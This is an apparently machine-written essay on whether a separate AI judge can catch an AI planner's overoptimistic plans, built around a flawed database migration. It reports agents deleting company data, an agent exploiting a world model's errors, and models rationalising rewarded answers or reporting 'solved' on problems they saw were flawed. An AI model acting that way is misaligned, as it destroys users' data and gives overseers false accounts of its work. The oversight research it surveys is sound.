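# Can a separate AI judge falsify another AI's optimistic plans before they are carried out?

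## Planners, plans and the separate judge

A planner is an AI system that proposes a course of action and predicts its result. A judge is a separate AI system that examines the plan before anyone carries it out and can object to it or stop it. The case for adding a judge starts from the suspicion that planners overestimate how well their plans will work.

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to move its customer database to a new server overnight. The agent plans to make a backup with the company's nightly backup job, copy it to the new server, switch the company's applications over, and delete the original database. It puts the chance of failure close to zero because the job's log has ended in "success" every night for a year. But the job has been skipping one table, so the last step will destroy the only copy of that table. The log doesn't show this, but comparing the table names in the live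 database with those in last night's backup file would reveal it in seconds, without changing anything on either machine.

Engineers have made this kind of mistake without any AI. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how an engineer at the software company meant to clear a secondary database server but wiped the primary one, removing about 300 GB of data before stopping. The team then looked for the daily backups and found the storage folder empty. The backup program had been failing because it was too old for the database. The receiving mail server had rejected the emails reporting the failures, and nobody was responsible for testing restores. GitLab recovered most of its data from a snapshot that an engineer had taken six hours earlier for another purpose.

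AI agents can delete data very quickly. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reported that a coding agent did so in nine seconds. The cause is less clear in a Swedish case from October 2026. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) relays a newspaper's report that an agent deleted the finished season of a reality series. The broadcaster's programme director denied that an agent had acted independently, and said the big problem was a backup that did not work. Whatever deleted the files, the production company, like GitLab, had a backup procedure that failed when it was needed.

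### What a plan claims

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and run it in a loop. The model writes a command, the computer executes it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt over several uncertain steps and interact with its environment "with little to no human oversight".

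Before it issues a command, the model often writes out some working, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought. In the database case, it might write that the backup job succeeded last night, so a full copy exists, so deleting the original is safe. A judge can use the trace because it shows the inference, but it is weaker evidence of what went on inside the model. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* that a model's stated rationale need not reflect the computation behind its answer.

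To choose steps, the planner needs an internal way to predict what its actions will cause, called a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses the term broadly, for any learned internal picture of how an environment is arranged, what condition it is in or how it changes, as long as the picture helps a system to interpret that environment, forecast it or choose what to do. Such a model leaves most things out, just as a weather model keeps only what is relevant to the forecast. A language model does not need a separate component for this, because learning to predict text full of actions and their consequences can teach it a good deal about both.

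*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that comes close enough to the best achievable results on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which can be extracted from its choices. If the agent can manage all goals of depth n (roughly, goals that need n steps of foresight), the extracted model's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as n grows. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, though the extracted model is less accurate.

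Neither proof helps with the skipped table, because a planner can be right about how databases behave but wrong about what one backup file contains. Zhu's notation distinguishes s, the actual state of the world, from o, the observation that reaches the agent. The missing table is a fact about s, but o contains only the word "success" from the log.

A plan is a sequence of actions together with the claim that, from the present situation, they will reach the goal. The definition includes the claim because a list of actions alone cannot be true or false. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines a plan more briefly as the sequence of actions an agent commits to executing, and stresses that the effects can be irreversible. Researchers in automated planning, an older branch of AI, state the claim exactly. Let s₀ be the present situation, a₁ to a_T the actions, and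 γ(s, a) the situation that results from doing a in s, with γ undefined where a is impossible. The plan is valid if each situation s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t) exists, so that every action is possible when its turn comes, and if the final situation s_T meets the goal. A computer can check this if somebody has written γ down in full.

In the database case, every step runs without an error, but the plan fails on the final condition because the company's goal includes having all its data in the morning. When the planner proposed the four steps, it implicitly predicted that the backup will be complete, that the new server will hold whatever the backup holds, and that nobody will need the original again. Falsifying the plan means showing that such a prediction is untrue, using a fact, a test or a counterexample (a case that meets all the plan's stated conditions but in which the plan still fails).

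### What a separate judge is, and what it is often confused with

The easiest check is for the planner to criticise its own plan. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) gives a model its plan back and instructs it to look up each action's preconditions in turn, verify that they hold and write down the resulting situation. The model then concludes that the plan is correct, that it is wrong or that it misses the goal. This can catch logical errors. On the database plan, though, the model would return to the same log line it had already accepted as proof.

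*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes several other checks that Google's Chrome browser runs side by side. One is a rule-based filter that requires the user to confirm before Chrome's agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks. Filters are predictable, but they respond to the type of action. A rule against deleting databases would block every sound migration along with the bad one, and a rule that allows deletion after a successful backup would have let the bad one through.

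Chrome also has a true judge, the User Alignment Critic, a second model that approves or vetoes each action the planning model proposes. Google shows it only a description of the action, not raw web content, so that a malicious page cannot mislead it directly. It mainly checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. Deleting the old database serves the goal of moving to a new one, so a judge that checked only this would approve the deletion. A judge that sees only descriptions of actions also could not open the backup file to find out more.

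A human reviewer could find the missing table, and a careful database administrator probably would. Chrome relies on people in this way for purchases and payments, where the agent is meant to stop and ask. But a person has little chance of stepping in during the nine seconds that Mallett describes. Handing the review to a machine would still leave people with some of the burden. Casper and colleagues warn that as developers use AI to oversee AI, human operators may struggle to verify the oversight.

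A check can also take place after the plan is carried out. Someone who counts the tables the next morning will discover the loss with certainty, and this is often good enough for actions that can be undone. Here the deletion can't be undone, so a check afterwards is too late. Dantas and colleagues, who reviewed 38 studies of safety methods for agents, sort checks by whether they happen before, during or after execution. The judge has to check the plan before execution, or at the latest between two steps, while the next step can still be delayed.

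Judges also differ in what they can see. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) uses a plan critic that reviews the task, the list of available tools and the plan before another model starts work. It is told to approve by default and to object only to a specific defect that a different plan would fix, because earlier research had found that models correcting themselves flag too much. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) instead places its critic in a copy of the agent's environment and tells it to check the work so far against the live state of the application, taking as many steps as it needs but only reading. With that kind of access to the company's servers, a critic could find the skipped table instead of having to guess from the plan alone.

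The instruction to approve by default risks more misses (flawed plans that get no objection) to avoid false alarms (objections to sound plans). Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, describes the same trade-off in fast "alarm" mechanisms that monitor other processes. He writes that crude pattern matching produces both errors, that training may reduce both, and that another mechanism has to decide when an alarm may interrupt.

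The idea of one system watching another is much older than language models. In the *B-Brains* section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky proposed that a mind could have an A-brain, which senses and acts on the outside world, and a B-brain, which senses and acts only on the A-brain. B could detect that A was repeating itself without knowing A's goals, though it might also interrupt a long but necessary calculation. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "Popperian creatures", after Karl Popper, for creatures that test possible actions internally and discard the bad ones before acting. This works only if their internal test environment contains plenty of information about the outside world. Alan Winfield's group in Bristol built a robot on this principle, which he describes in *On internal models, consequence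 engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014). Every half second, the robot simulated about 30 possible next actions, and a "consequence engine" running beside the controller blocked the harmful ones but did not choose which action to take.

### The argument for a judge, and an objection

The proposal comes down to four premises.

1. Planners are optimistic: their forecasts of a plan's success are, on average, higher than the results.
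2. Plans make claims that a fact or a test can show to be false before anyone acts.
3. A judge with no stake in the plan's success will look where the planner does not.
4. Another machine can read and test a machine's plan.

If all of these claims hold, a judge should be able to stop some bad plans with a few checks. Some of the claims are less certain than others.

There is some direct evidence that AI planners are optimistic. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave four models 50 planning tasks, ten of which had no solution. Across 1,800 episodes, the systems recognised an impossible task less than 10% of the time but almost never called a solvable task impossible, so nearly all their mistakes about feasibility were optimistic. One of the four models was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is small and now old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the strongest current planners. A planner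 that erred equally in both directions would need a judge that could raise its forecasts as well as lower them.

In the database case, the plan makes a claim that a judge can test by comparing two lists. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues separate actions that inspect the world from actions that change it, and a judge can use the first kind freely as long as inspection takes little effort and does no harm. When their models had to write a complete plan in advance, the best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks. When the models acted step by step, with tools for inspecting the current situation, no configuration solved more than 40%, and they changed things far more often than they inspected them. Some claims can't be tested by inspection, such as a prediction that customers will put up with an hour's outage.

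The premise about the stake is the most doubtful. A judge that gains nothing from the plan's success has no reason to avoid the backup file, but it still needs a reason to open it. If training has led both systems to treat the word "success" as sufficient evidence, they make a shared error that the check does not reveal, and the second approval makes the company no safer.

A machine's plan is usually text or code, while a person's stays partly in their head. A developer can therefore give a second system the machine's whole plan and a copy of the environment to test it in. The reasoning trace is less dependable than the rest of what the judge receives, and Casper and colleagues list keeping these traces honest and readable among the research still to do.

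Even if all four premises hold, the judge may correct every detail it disputes and still leave the planner's main mistake in place. Planners derive their steps from a top-down theory, a general belief about how things work. In the example, it might be the belief that a migration is safe when every tool involved reports success. The judge compares table names and finds the skipped table. This is a bottom-up check, a test of a single step, fact or prediction against observation. The planner adds the table to the backup job, runs the job again, gets "success" and proceeds without changing its theory. If a forgotten billing program is still writing to the old server after the backup, the revised plan will lose those records too, and the logs will again show no errors.

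Dennett (2024), in *Cesta k inteligencii*, the Slovak translation of a talk he gave in 1984, explains how a belief like this escapes attention. A planner with limited time has to treat some features of the world as fixed and not track them, so it never considers whether they really are fixed. Harmless simplifications can then add up to a large error. Once the error shows, Dennett says, the dull response is to correct the course and carry on as before, while the clever one is to notice how often corrections are needed and start to suspect an unseen cause.

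## Why a planner's forecasts come out too favourable

On ordinary programming work, AI agents succeed far less often than they forecast. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks in existing codebases, which typically required changes to several files. For each task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the files but not run any code. In some trials it gave its estimate before the work began, and in others after seeing the finished patch (the first agent's changes to the code). The averages were as follows.

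| Model | Tasks solved | Forecast before the work | Forecast after seeing the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% |

The errors are mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed attempts put the chance of success at 70% or more, while only 11% of the forecasts for successful attempts put it below 30%. The one exception was Claude Opus 4.5 three-quarters of the way through the work, when its average forecast had dropped to 17%, below its actual success rate. But its confidence fell slightly more on attempts that later succeeded than on those that failed, so the drop did not help identify which attempts would fail.

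Those models are about a year old, but *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found the same overconfidence in October 2026. On long, specialised tasks, agents on average predicted higher scores for themselves than they got. The small model was more overconfident than the larger ones, and the reasoning setting had almost no effect.

Three mechanisms could make a planner's forecasts too favourable. The planner may compare several plans and pick the one it has overrated most. It may find a plan that works only inside its faulty world model. It may also steer its own thinking towards the conclusion it prefers, which, unlike the first two, requires something like a desire.

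### Choosing the highest score

Suppose the planner draws up ten ways to move the company's database, scores each out of 100 and proposes the one with the highest score. Suppose too that its scoring is unbiased, meaning that if it scored the same plan many times, the average would be the plan's true value. The winning score will still be too high on average. Each score is the plan's true value plus an error, and a plan comes top partly because it is good and partly because its error happened to raise its score. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

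When a planner overrates a plan, its forecast has often left out a problem. A plan to delete the old database straight after the backup looks quick and cheap, but it looks safe only because the forecast doesn't account for a table that the backup skipped. A plan to keep the old server running for another month would score lower because the forecast does include the cost of running it.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write V for a plan's score and μ for its true value. Let c be the plan with the highest score, which the planner chooses, and b the plan that is really best. Then

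V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The left-hand step holds because no plan is worth more than b, so subtracting μ_b takes away at least as much as subtracting μ_c. The right-hand step holds because no plan scores higher than c. The last quantity, V_b − μ_b, averages zero because the scores are unbiased and b is selected by its true value, not its score. So whatever the planner's goals are, the average of V_c − μ_c, the amount by which the chosen plan's score overstates its value, cannot be negative.

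Suppose all ten plans have a true value of 60, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each score has an 84% chance of being below 70. The chance that all ten are below 70 is 0.84^10, or about 18%, so the highest score will usually be above 70. Smith and Winkler's figures, which Ben-Haim reproduces, put the highest of ten scores an average of 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. The planner will therefore, on average, forecast a value of about 75 for a plan that is worth 60.

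Comparing more plans increases the overstatement, though each extra plan adds less than the one before. The overstatement is 8.5 points with three plans and, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, about 20 with thirty. A planner that searches more thoroughly may well find a better plan, but its forecast for that plan will be further off unless it corrects for the search.

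Ten equally good plans are the worst case. When plans differ a lot in true value, the best one usually wins on merit, with less help from luck. But the overstatement shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction* (2007) explains that an error in their simulation made the original figures too small. For three plans whose true values lie 10 points apart, again with errors of 10 points, the corrected overstatement is 5.4 points, up from 2.2 in the original paper. Even when the plans lie 20 points apart and the planner picks the right one 92% of the time, the chosen plan's score is 2.1 points too high.

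The effect is weaker when the plans share the same errors. Smith and Winkler's example has two equally good options, each as likely to be scored too high as too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one score is too high, and the planner will pick an overrated option. If the errors always go the same way, both scores are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the choice adds no bias. In the database case, if all ten plans relied on the same backup, the planner's mistake about the backup would raise all ten scores together without changing their order. The planner would still expect too much, but not because it chose the highest-scoring plan, and comparing the plans could not reveal the mistake.

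Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as a noisy measurement and combine it with what the planner knew beforehand. In the simplest version, the corrected value is

w × V + (1 − w) × m, where w = 1 / (1 + (s_e / s_t)²)

Here m is the average value of plans of this kind, s_e is the standard deviation of the scoring errors, and s_t is the standard deviation of the plans' true values. When the ten plans are equally good, s_t and the weight w are both zero, so every corrected value is 60, the plans' true value. If the true values instead have a standard deviation of 10 points around 60, the same as the errors, w is one half. The highest of ten scores then averages about 82, and the formula reduces it to about 71, which is the average true value of plans selected this way.

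If the planner is equally unsure about every plan, the correction lowers the forecasts but doesn't change their order. It can change the decision when some estimates are less certain than others, because a planner that doesn't apply it tends to favour the plans it understands least. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities with the same spread of true effects. Half had good evidence behind them and half were speculative, with errors four times as large. Picking the highest estimate meant picking a speculative charity 93% of the time, usually wrongly. The correction gave the well-evidenced estimates a weight of 0.8 and the speculative ones 0.2. With those weights, the choice went to a well-evidenced charity 90% of the time and was right about 75% of the time.

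The correction is easy to calculate, but the planner has to know how large its errors are and how much the true values of such plans vary. Ben-Haim asks where those probabilities are supposed to come from, and titotal points out that an evaluator rarely observes either spread directly. If the planner guesses them badly, the correction adds a new error. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* suggests putting the most effort into testing whichever option looks best, then marking it down for any remaining doubt. A second, independent estimate of the winning plan would also help, because that estimate's errors did not influence which plan was chosen.

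Selection cannot explain all of the optimism that Kaddour and colleagues measured. Some agents gave forecasts before the work began, when they had only a task and a codebase, with no finished patches to choose from. Those built on Gemini 3 Pro still put the chance of success at 99%.

### Errors in the world model

Scoring ten plans is a limited form of search. A planner can also try thousands of action sequences in its world model and keep adjusting the ones that do well. The world model's mistakes persist from one trial to the next, unlike random noise. If it wrongly predicts that an action is harmless, the search can home in on that mistake and build a plan around it.

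In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained neural networks to imitate a version of the shooter Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs. They then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation and scored it by the number of time steps it survived. When the imitation behaved almost deterministically, the agent averaged 2,086 steps there but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than an agent moving at random. It had learned to exploit the imitation's errors by moving in ways that kept the monsters from firing.

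Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to raise the imitation's "temperature", a setting that controls how much chance enters into each predicted frame, so that a trick that worked once might fail the next time. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work, reports that an agent trained this way averaged 918 steps in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game (750 counted as solving the game), so the forecast was now too low. Training in a world harder than the real one can therefore make a planner's forecasts pessimistic instead of optimistic, but somebody has to find the right setting by testing in the real game.

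The training method varied the settings of a very small controller and kept the variations that scored best, whatever their effect on the monsters. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes such an agent as optimising "against the quirks of a neural network". This kind of optimisation requires only a score, a flawed model and enough search.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows how hard this is to rule out. Call a rule for choosing actions a policy, and let J(π) be the average reward that policy π earns in reality and Ĵ(π) the average reward that the world model predicts for it. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

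J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

The model ranks the worse of two policies higher. The paper proves that if the planner can choose from a large enough range of policies, every world model reverses some pair in this way, unless it ranks all policies in their true order or ranks them all equal, which makes it useless for planning. Restricting the planner to a short list of policies does not guarantee safety either. A planner that tolerates small reversals can avoid larger ones if it does not look too far ahead, and the paper calculates how far is safe.

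The theorem is about how plans are ranked, but a planner can be too optimistic even when it ranks them correctly. A world model that added 20 points to every plan's true score would keep the plans in the right order and still overestimate each one. The theorem also proves only that at least one pair of plans is ranked in the wrong order, and a planner that considers few plans may never encounter such a pair.

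A world model can be too favourable even before anyone searches it for errors, as a case from robotics shows. *GroundedDream* (2026) compared weaker and stronger versions of a robot control program on tasks such as placing objects. Each version ran in several learned world models and in a conventional simulator, from the same starting positions. Two of the world models overestimated the success rate throughout, most of all for the weaker versions, which made good and bad programs look more alike than they were. The paper explains this by noting that a world model trained mainly on successful demonstrations can stay too optimistic when a program strays from what the demonstrations contained. The paper's own world model, which was aligned more closely with the physics, gave results much closer to the simulator's. Because the comparison was with a simulator, a real robot might give different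 results.

Something similar could affect language models if their training text describes finished work more often than abandoned work. That would help explain high forecasts made before any plan exists, but it is a guess that neither *GroundedDream* nor Kaddour and colleagues tested.

### Wants that steer thought

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has described in some detail how wanting a plan to succeed could distort the planning. His account is about the human brain, but he expects much of it to apply to AI.

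In this account, the brain learns in two ways. A world model produces thoughts, and it learns by predicting sensory input and correcting itself when a prediction fails. A second system learns from reward and gives each thought a value, which Byrnes calls its valence. The brain keeps a thought with positive valence and builds on it, but drops one with negative valence and tries something else. The first kind of learning keeps plain wishful thinking in check. For example, a person who hopes to find money in an empty wallet stops expecting it once they look inside.

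Someone who wants to open a coconut but doesn't know how will keep the open coconut in mind and search for a first step that could lead to it. A thought's valence is the sum of the valences of its parts, so even a half-formed plan gets some value from the open coconut at its end. That keeps the problem attractive to think about, so the person keeps searching.

Looking for ways a plan could fail is unpleasant, because the planner has to keep in mind the failure and the embarrassment and extra work it would bring. Each idea that leads towards the failure becomes less appealing, and the planner will take almost any excuse to stop. The planner ends up with many ways to succeed and few ways to fail, so the forecast will be too high even if everything on both lists is true. Byrnes sees this reluctance to look for failures as the reason why organisations often give the job of attacking a plan to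 a separate "red team", whose members want to find a failure.

Desire can also bias belief by affecting which evidence gets examined. People can't believe something at will, but they can choose what to read, whom to talk to and what to leave unexamined. The world model then learns accurately, but from a biased sample. In the database case, a planner that wanted the migration to be safe could make too favourable a forecast by leaving the backup file unopened, even if it would have read the file correctly.

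Byrnes allows for exceptions. An anxious parent whose child is late home imagines one disaster after another without wanting any of them, and Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention. Few people deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong and learn from such experiences to check. In politics, a mistaken belief rarely harms the believer directly, so people get much less of that training.

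Scott Alexander makes a related distinction in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* between behavioural and epistemic parts of the brain. Learning from reward improves the behavioural parts, which become less likely to choose a trip to lion country after a bad one. The epistemic parts would become unreliable if they learned this way. The visual cortex, for example, would learn not to recognise lions, because seeing one is unpleasant. Actions that produce knowledge, such as turning to look at a yellowish blob in the corner of one's eye, are harder to classify. Most people would look at the blob, but many of them avoid opening their budgeting software when they suspect that they are behind on their taxes. Alexander speculates that thinking about taxes relies partly on circuits that reward can change, which could teach someone not to check without convincing them that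 they have paid.

In *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander answered several readers who objected that a system that maximises its total reward should want to see the lion, because being eaten is much worse than being frightened. In their view, people neglect their taxes because the penalty is years away. Alexander replied with the example of an investor who checks a price every day but never sells. He likes seeing a green arrow more than a red one, and no later event would correct him if he misread them, yet he never starts to see red arrows as green. So delay cannot be the whole explanation, at least for vision. Another reader suggested that one visual area is rewarded for noticing anything scary or exciting, including a lion, even when it is bad news for the person.

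Delay still matters for AI agents, because they can end up in the taxpayer's position. Suppose that in training an agent earns its reward when the migration finishes and the log shows "success". Opening the backup file takes extra steps. If the missing table is discovered only weeks later, after the reward has been given, training will teach the agent to leave the file unopened, whether we call the result a desire or a habit.

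Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe a more extreme possibility in their theoretical work on agents. They imagine an agent with an epistemic subsystem, which tries to form accurate beliefs, and an instrumental subsystem, which acts and uses those beliefs to track its success. If the instrumental subsystem becomes much more capable than the epistemic one, it may find it easier to fool the epistemic subsystem than to improve the world. This can happen without any discomfort, because the instrumental subsystem judges its success by beliefs it can influence. Separating the two subsystems does not solve the problem by itself, because the instrumental subsystem still controls where the agent goes and what it looks at.

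Byrnes argues that any capable AI will have some tendency to forecast too favourably. If an AI can use its full intelligence and motivation to direct its own thinking, including what it learns about next, then its motivation influences which thoughts it continues and which evidence it sees, as in people. Byrnes doubts that an AI without this ability, such as GPT-4, will do original science at a human level. Agents that write long reasoning traces and decide which files to open come closer to this kind of self-direction than GPT-4 did.

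One reply is that an AI's way of assessing thoughts need not be as rigid as a brain's. Its designers could make the assessment depend on context, so that "and then the plan fails" counts as a good thought when the system is looking for flaws and a bad one when it is choosing what to do. An AI might also simulate a hypothetical situation more completely than a person can, and so judge it on its own terms. Byrnes guesses, with low confidence, that this would not work. Planning and looking for flaws are often mixed in the same train of thought, and the system must still decide how much time to give each, so it has to weigh them on a common scale. He thinks a workable version would end up much like a person who has learned good habits of self-criticism.

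He also expects a sufficiently intelligent AI to see the value of accurate beliefs and to acquire such habits without being told. His argument therefore gives a reason to expect some bias, but how much would remain in a well-trained planner has to be measured.

### Motivated reasoning in language models

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used reinforcement learning to give a small open model, Llama 3 8B, a fixed preference. In different runs, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, for choosing risky or safe options, or for choosing immediate or delayed rewards. They then gave each model a "constitution", a list of principles requiring the opposite. As training progressed, the models followed the constitution less often and, in their reasoning traces, increasingly distorted its principles to fit the answer they had been trained to give.

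Training distorted the models' reasoning towards both caution and risk. Given a principle to pick the highest possible payoff, a model trained to play safe still chose the guaranteed option and argued that certainty was the highest payoff. A model trained to take risks was given a principle favouring safety, but argued that the potential reward was worth the risk in this case. So the bias followed whatever the training had rewarded, and rewarding pessimism would produce unjustified pessimism.

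Except in the tests with harmful requests, the instructions asked the model to state its preferred choice first and then explain how the principles supported it, which comes close to asking for a rationalisation. Howe and Carroll also tried instructions without this step and found a smaller but still meaningful increase. They did not ask the models to forecast any results, so their experiment shows that reward distorted how the models defended a choice, which is not quite the same as distorting what they expected to happen.

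Weaker judges had trouble with these traces. Howe and Carroll used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, to rate how genuine the reasoning was. Under one version of its instructions, it missed 20% of the motivated reasoning, which the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro caught. Under a later version, it appeared to raise many false alarms. Occasionally it accepted a wrong answer because of the reasoning in the trace. In one test, the constitution favoured the greatest long-term benefit, but the model being judged chose a sword available today over a far better one in a year's time. Its reasoning was that the better sword might disappoint and might not be needed by then. The judge accepted this and marked the answer correct. In such cases, a judge that saw the answer without the reasoning marked it wrong.

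A model can also correctly notice a flaw in a problem and still report success. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid version and a version made physically impossible by a changed value or assumption. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. Its left end must lift by 3.49 mm, but the flawed version includes a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward at that end. The models had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and nothing warned them that a problem might be flawed.

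Three recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, received 90 flawed problems in total and failed to reject 12. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but in 11 of them the model set the bad information aside, solved a corrected problem and reported "solved". A program that read only the status would miss the flaw. In five of the 11 replies, the correction appeared only in the prose, not in the structured part of the answer. Eight of the 12 cases involved the beam with the gauge, where it is natural to ignore one reading, so the pattern may be less common in other kinds of problem.

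The older Sonnet 5 failed differently. In 14 of its 30 flawed problems, it ran the check that would have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from the result. In the beam problem, it took the impossible reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down. Motivated reasoning may explain these errors, but a poor grasp of mechanics would explain them equally well, and the experiment does not show which was the cause.

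Yang and Wang later repeated the test with four Anthropic models and changed the answer options. In one condition, the models could answer "solved" or "flawed" instead of "solved" or "cannot solve", and had to name and explain any defect. This change had both benefits and drawbacks.

| Model | Flawed problems rejected: "cannot solve" offered | Flawed problems rejected: "flawed" offered | Valid problems solved: "cannot solve" offered | Valid problems solved: "flawed" offered |
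|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the flawed problems in three earlier runs with the original options, but only 12 this time, so part of its improvement may be due to chance or a change in the model that Anthropic was serving. In the other rows, a small change in the form still had a large effect. Some of that effect probably comes from better reporting, since a model that has already noticed a flaw now has a place to report it. But when Opus 4.8 missed flaws in the first round of tests, it had mostly failed to state them, which suggests that the new form also prompted it to look for them. With the new form, three of the four models solved fewer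 valid problems, and Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each called two valid problems flawed.

This can happen even if the model has no preference for its answer being right. Yang and Wang mention two explanations from earlier research. One is that scoring by accuracy alone rewards a model for answering over abstaining, and the other is that models tend to comply even with requests they recognise as illogical. Either would push a model towards reporting "solved", whatever its working showed, though their experiment tested neither. Such a report would mislead its reader as much as the "success" in the backup log.

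Agents also skip checks when they have no obvious stake in the answer. In one task in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, agents could answer astronomy questions with their own underlying model or pass them to a specialist model that was in fact weaker. They rarely rejected the specialist model. The paper suggests that they may assume a specialist is better, or that they never test what their own model would have answered.

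Kaddour and colleagues tested whether the optimism they had measured came from models favouring their own work. They had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro each judge patches written by both models, using 25 tasks. Only GPT rated its own patches higher, with an average forecast of 74% for its own and 51% for Gemini's. Gemini's forecasts averaged 72% for its own patches and 91% for GPT's. The forecasts were too high in every combination, even when the model had not written the patches and had nothing to gain from their success.

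## What it takes to falsify a plan before it is carried out

If planners are optimistic on average, a judge can lower every forecast, but it still won't know which plan will fail. The judge needs evidence against a particular plan to predict that it will fail, and what counts as evidence depends on what the plan claims.

Most plans rest on a claim of the form "whenever conditions H hold, these actions bring about P". *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) writes such a claim as H(x) ⇒ P(x), meaning that P is true in every case x where H is true. A counterexample is a case x* in which H(x*) is true and P(x*) is false. In the database case, H might be that the backup log ends in "success" and the new server has enough space, and P that every record is on the new server in the morning. If the server has enough space but the job skips a table one night and still logs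 "success", then H is true and P is false, which refutes the claim however many other nights went well.

The planner also claims that the plan will work from the present situation, so a judge can object that H does not hold now. A plan that needs 500 GB of free space will fail tonight on a new server with only 300 GB free, even if the claim "whenever there are 500 GB free, this works" is true.

Both H and P have to be on record before the check. Otherwise, a planner faced with the missing table can reply that it had assumed a complete backup, and so blame a background assumption instead of its plan. An added condition such as "the backup contains every table" helps the judge, because the judge can check it. But if the condition is "nothing unforeseen happens", no case could count against the plan.

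A judge can find a counterexample before execution in several ways.

| Source | What the judge does | Database case |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts | Compares the claim with facts already on record | The plan allows two hours to copy 4 terabytes, but the network carries 1 gigabit per second, so copying takes almost nine |
| Preconditions | Checks that each step is possible when its turn comes | The deletion requires a full copy elsewhere, and there is none |
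| Simulation | Runs the plan in a model of the servers | The new server runs out of disk space halfway through the copy |
| Formal search | Looks through the situations that H allows for one in which P fails | A customer places an order after the backup and before the switch |
| Small reversible test | Tries part of the plan where it can undo the result | The restored backup has a table missing |

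For the reversible test, the judge starts a spare machine with no connection to the company's applications, restores last night's backup on it and counts the rows in each table. Suppose the live database has 48,200 customers, 310,000 orders and 95,000 invoices, while the restored copy has 48,150 customers, 309,400 orders and no invoices table. The small differences are probably rows added since the backup ran, so an objection based on them would be a false alarm, but the missing table refutes the plan. The judge then wipes the spare machine, and neither server has changed.

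Restoring a backup and counting the rows in each table takes hours, whereas comparing table names takes seconds, but it catches more. A backup file can contain a table's name without its rows, or be too damaged to restore. At GitLab, this test would have failed at once because the storage folder was empty. Row counts would still miss wrong values in a table that has all its rows. The test also temporarily puts a second copy of customers' personal data on another machine.

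### Following the plan step by step

Programs that check a plan's preconditions (what must be true before each action) have existed for decades. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes one that checked several thousand plans for an international planning competition. Its input is a description of the problem in PDDL, a standard planning language, which lists the present facts, the goal, and each action's preconditions and effects (what the action makes true or false). The program checks the first action's preconditions against the present facts, applies the action's effects to get a new set of facts, and moves on to the next action. After the last action, it compares the final facts with the goal.

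Suppose the database has three tables, customers, orders and invoices, but the backup job's list names only the first two. The validator would go through the plan like this:

| Step | Preconditions | Do they hold? | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the backup job | The old server is running | Yes | The backup file contains customers and orders |
| 2. Copy the backup to the new server | The backup file exists | Yes | The new server has customers and orders |
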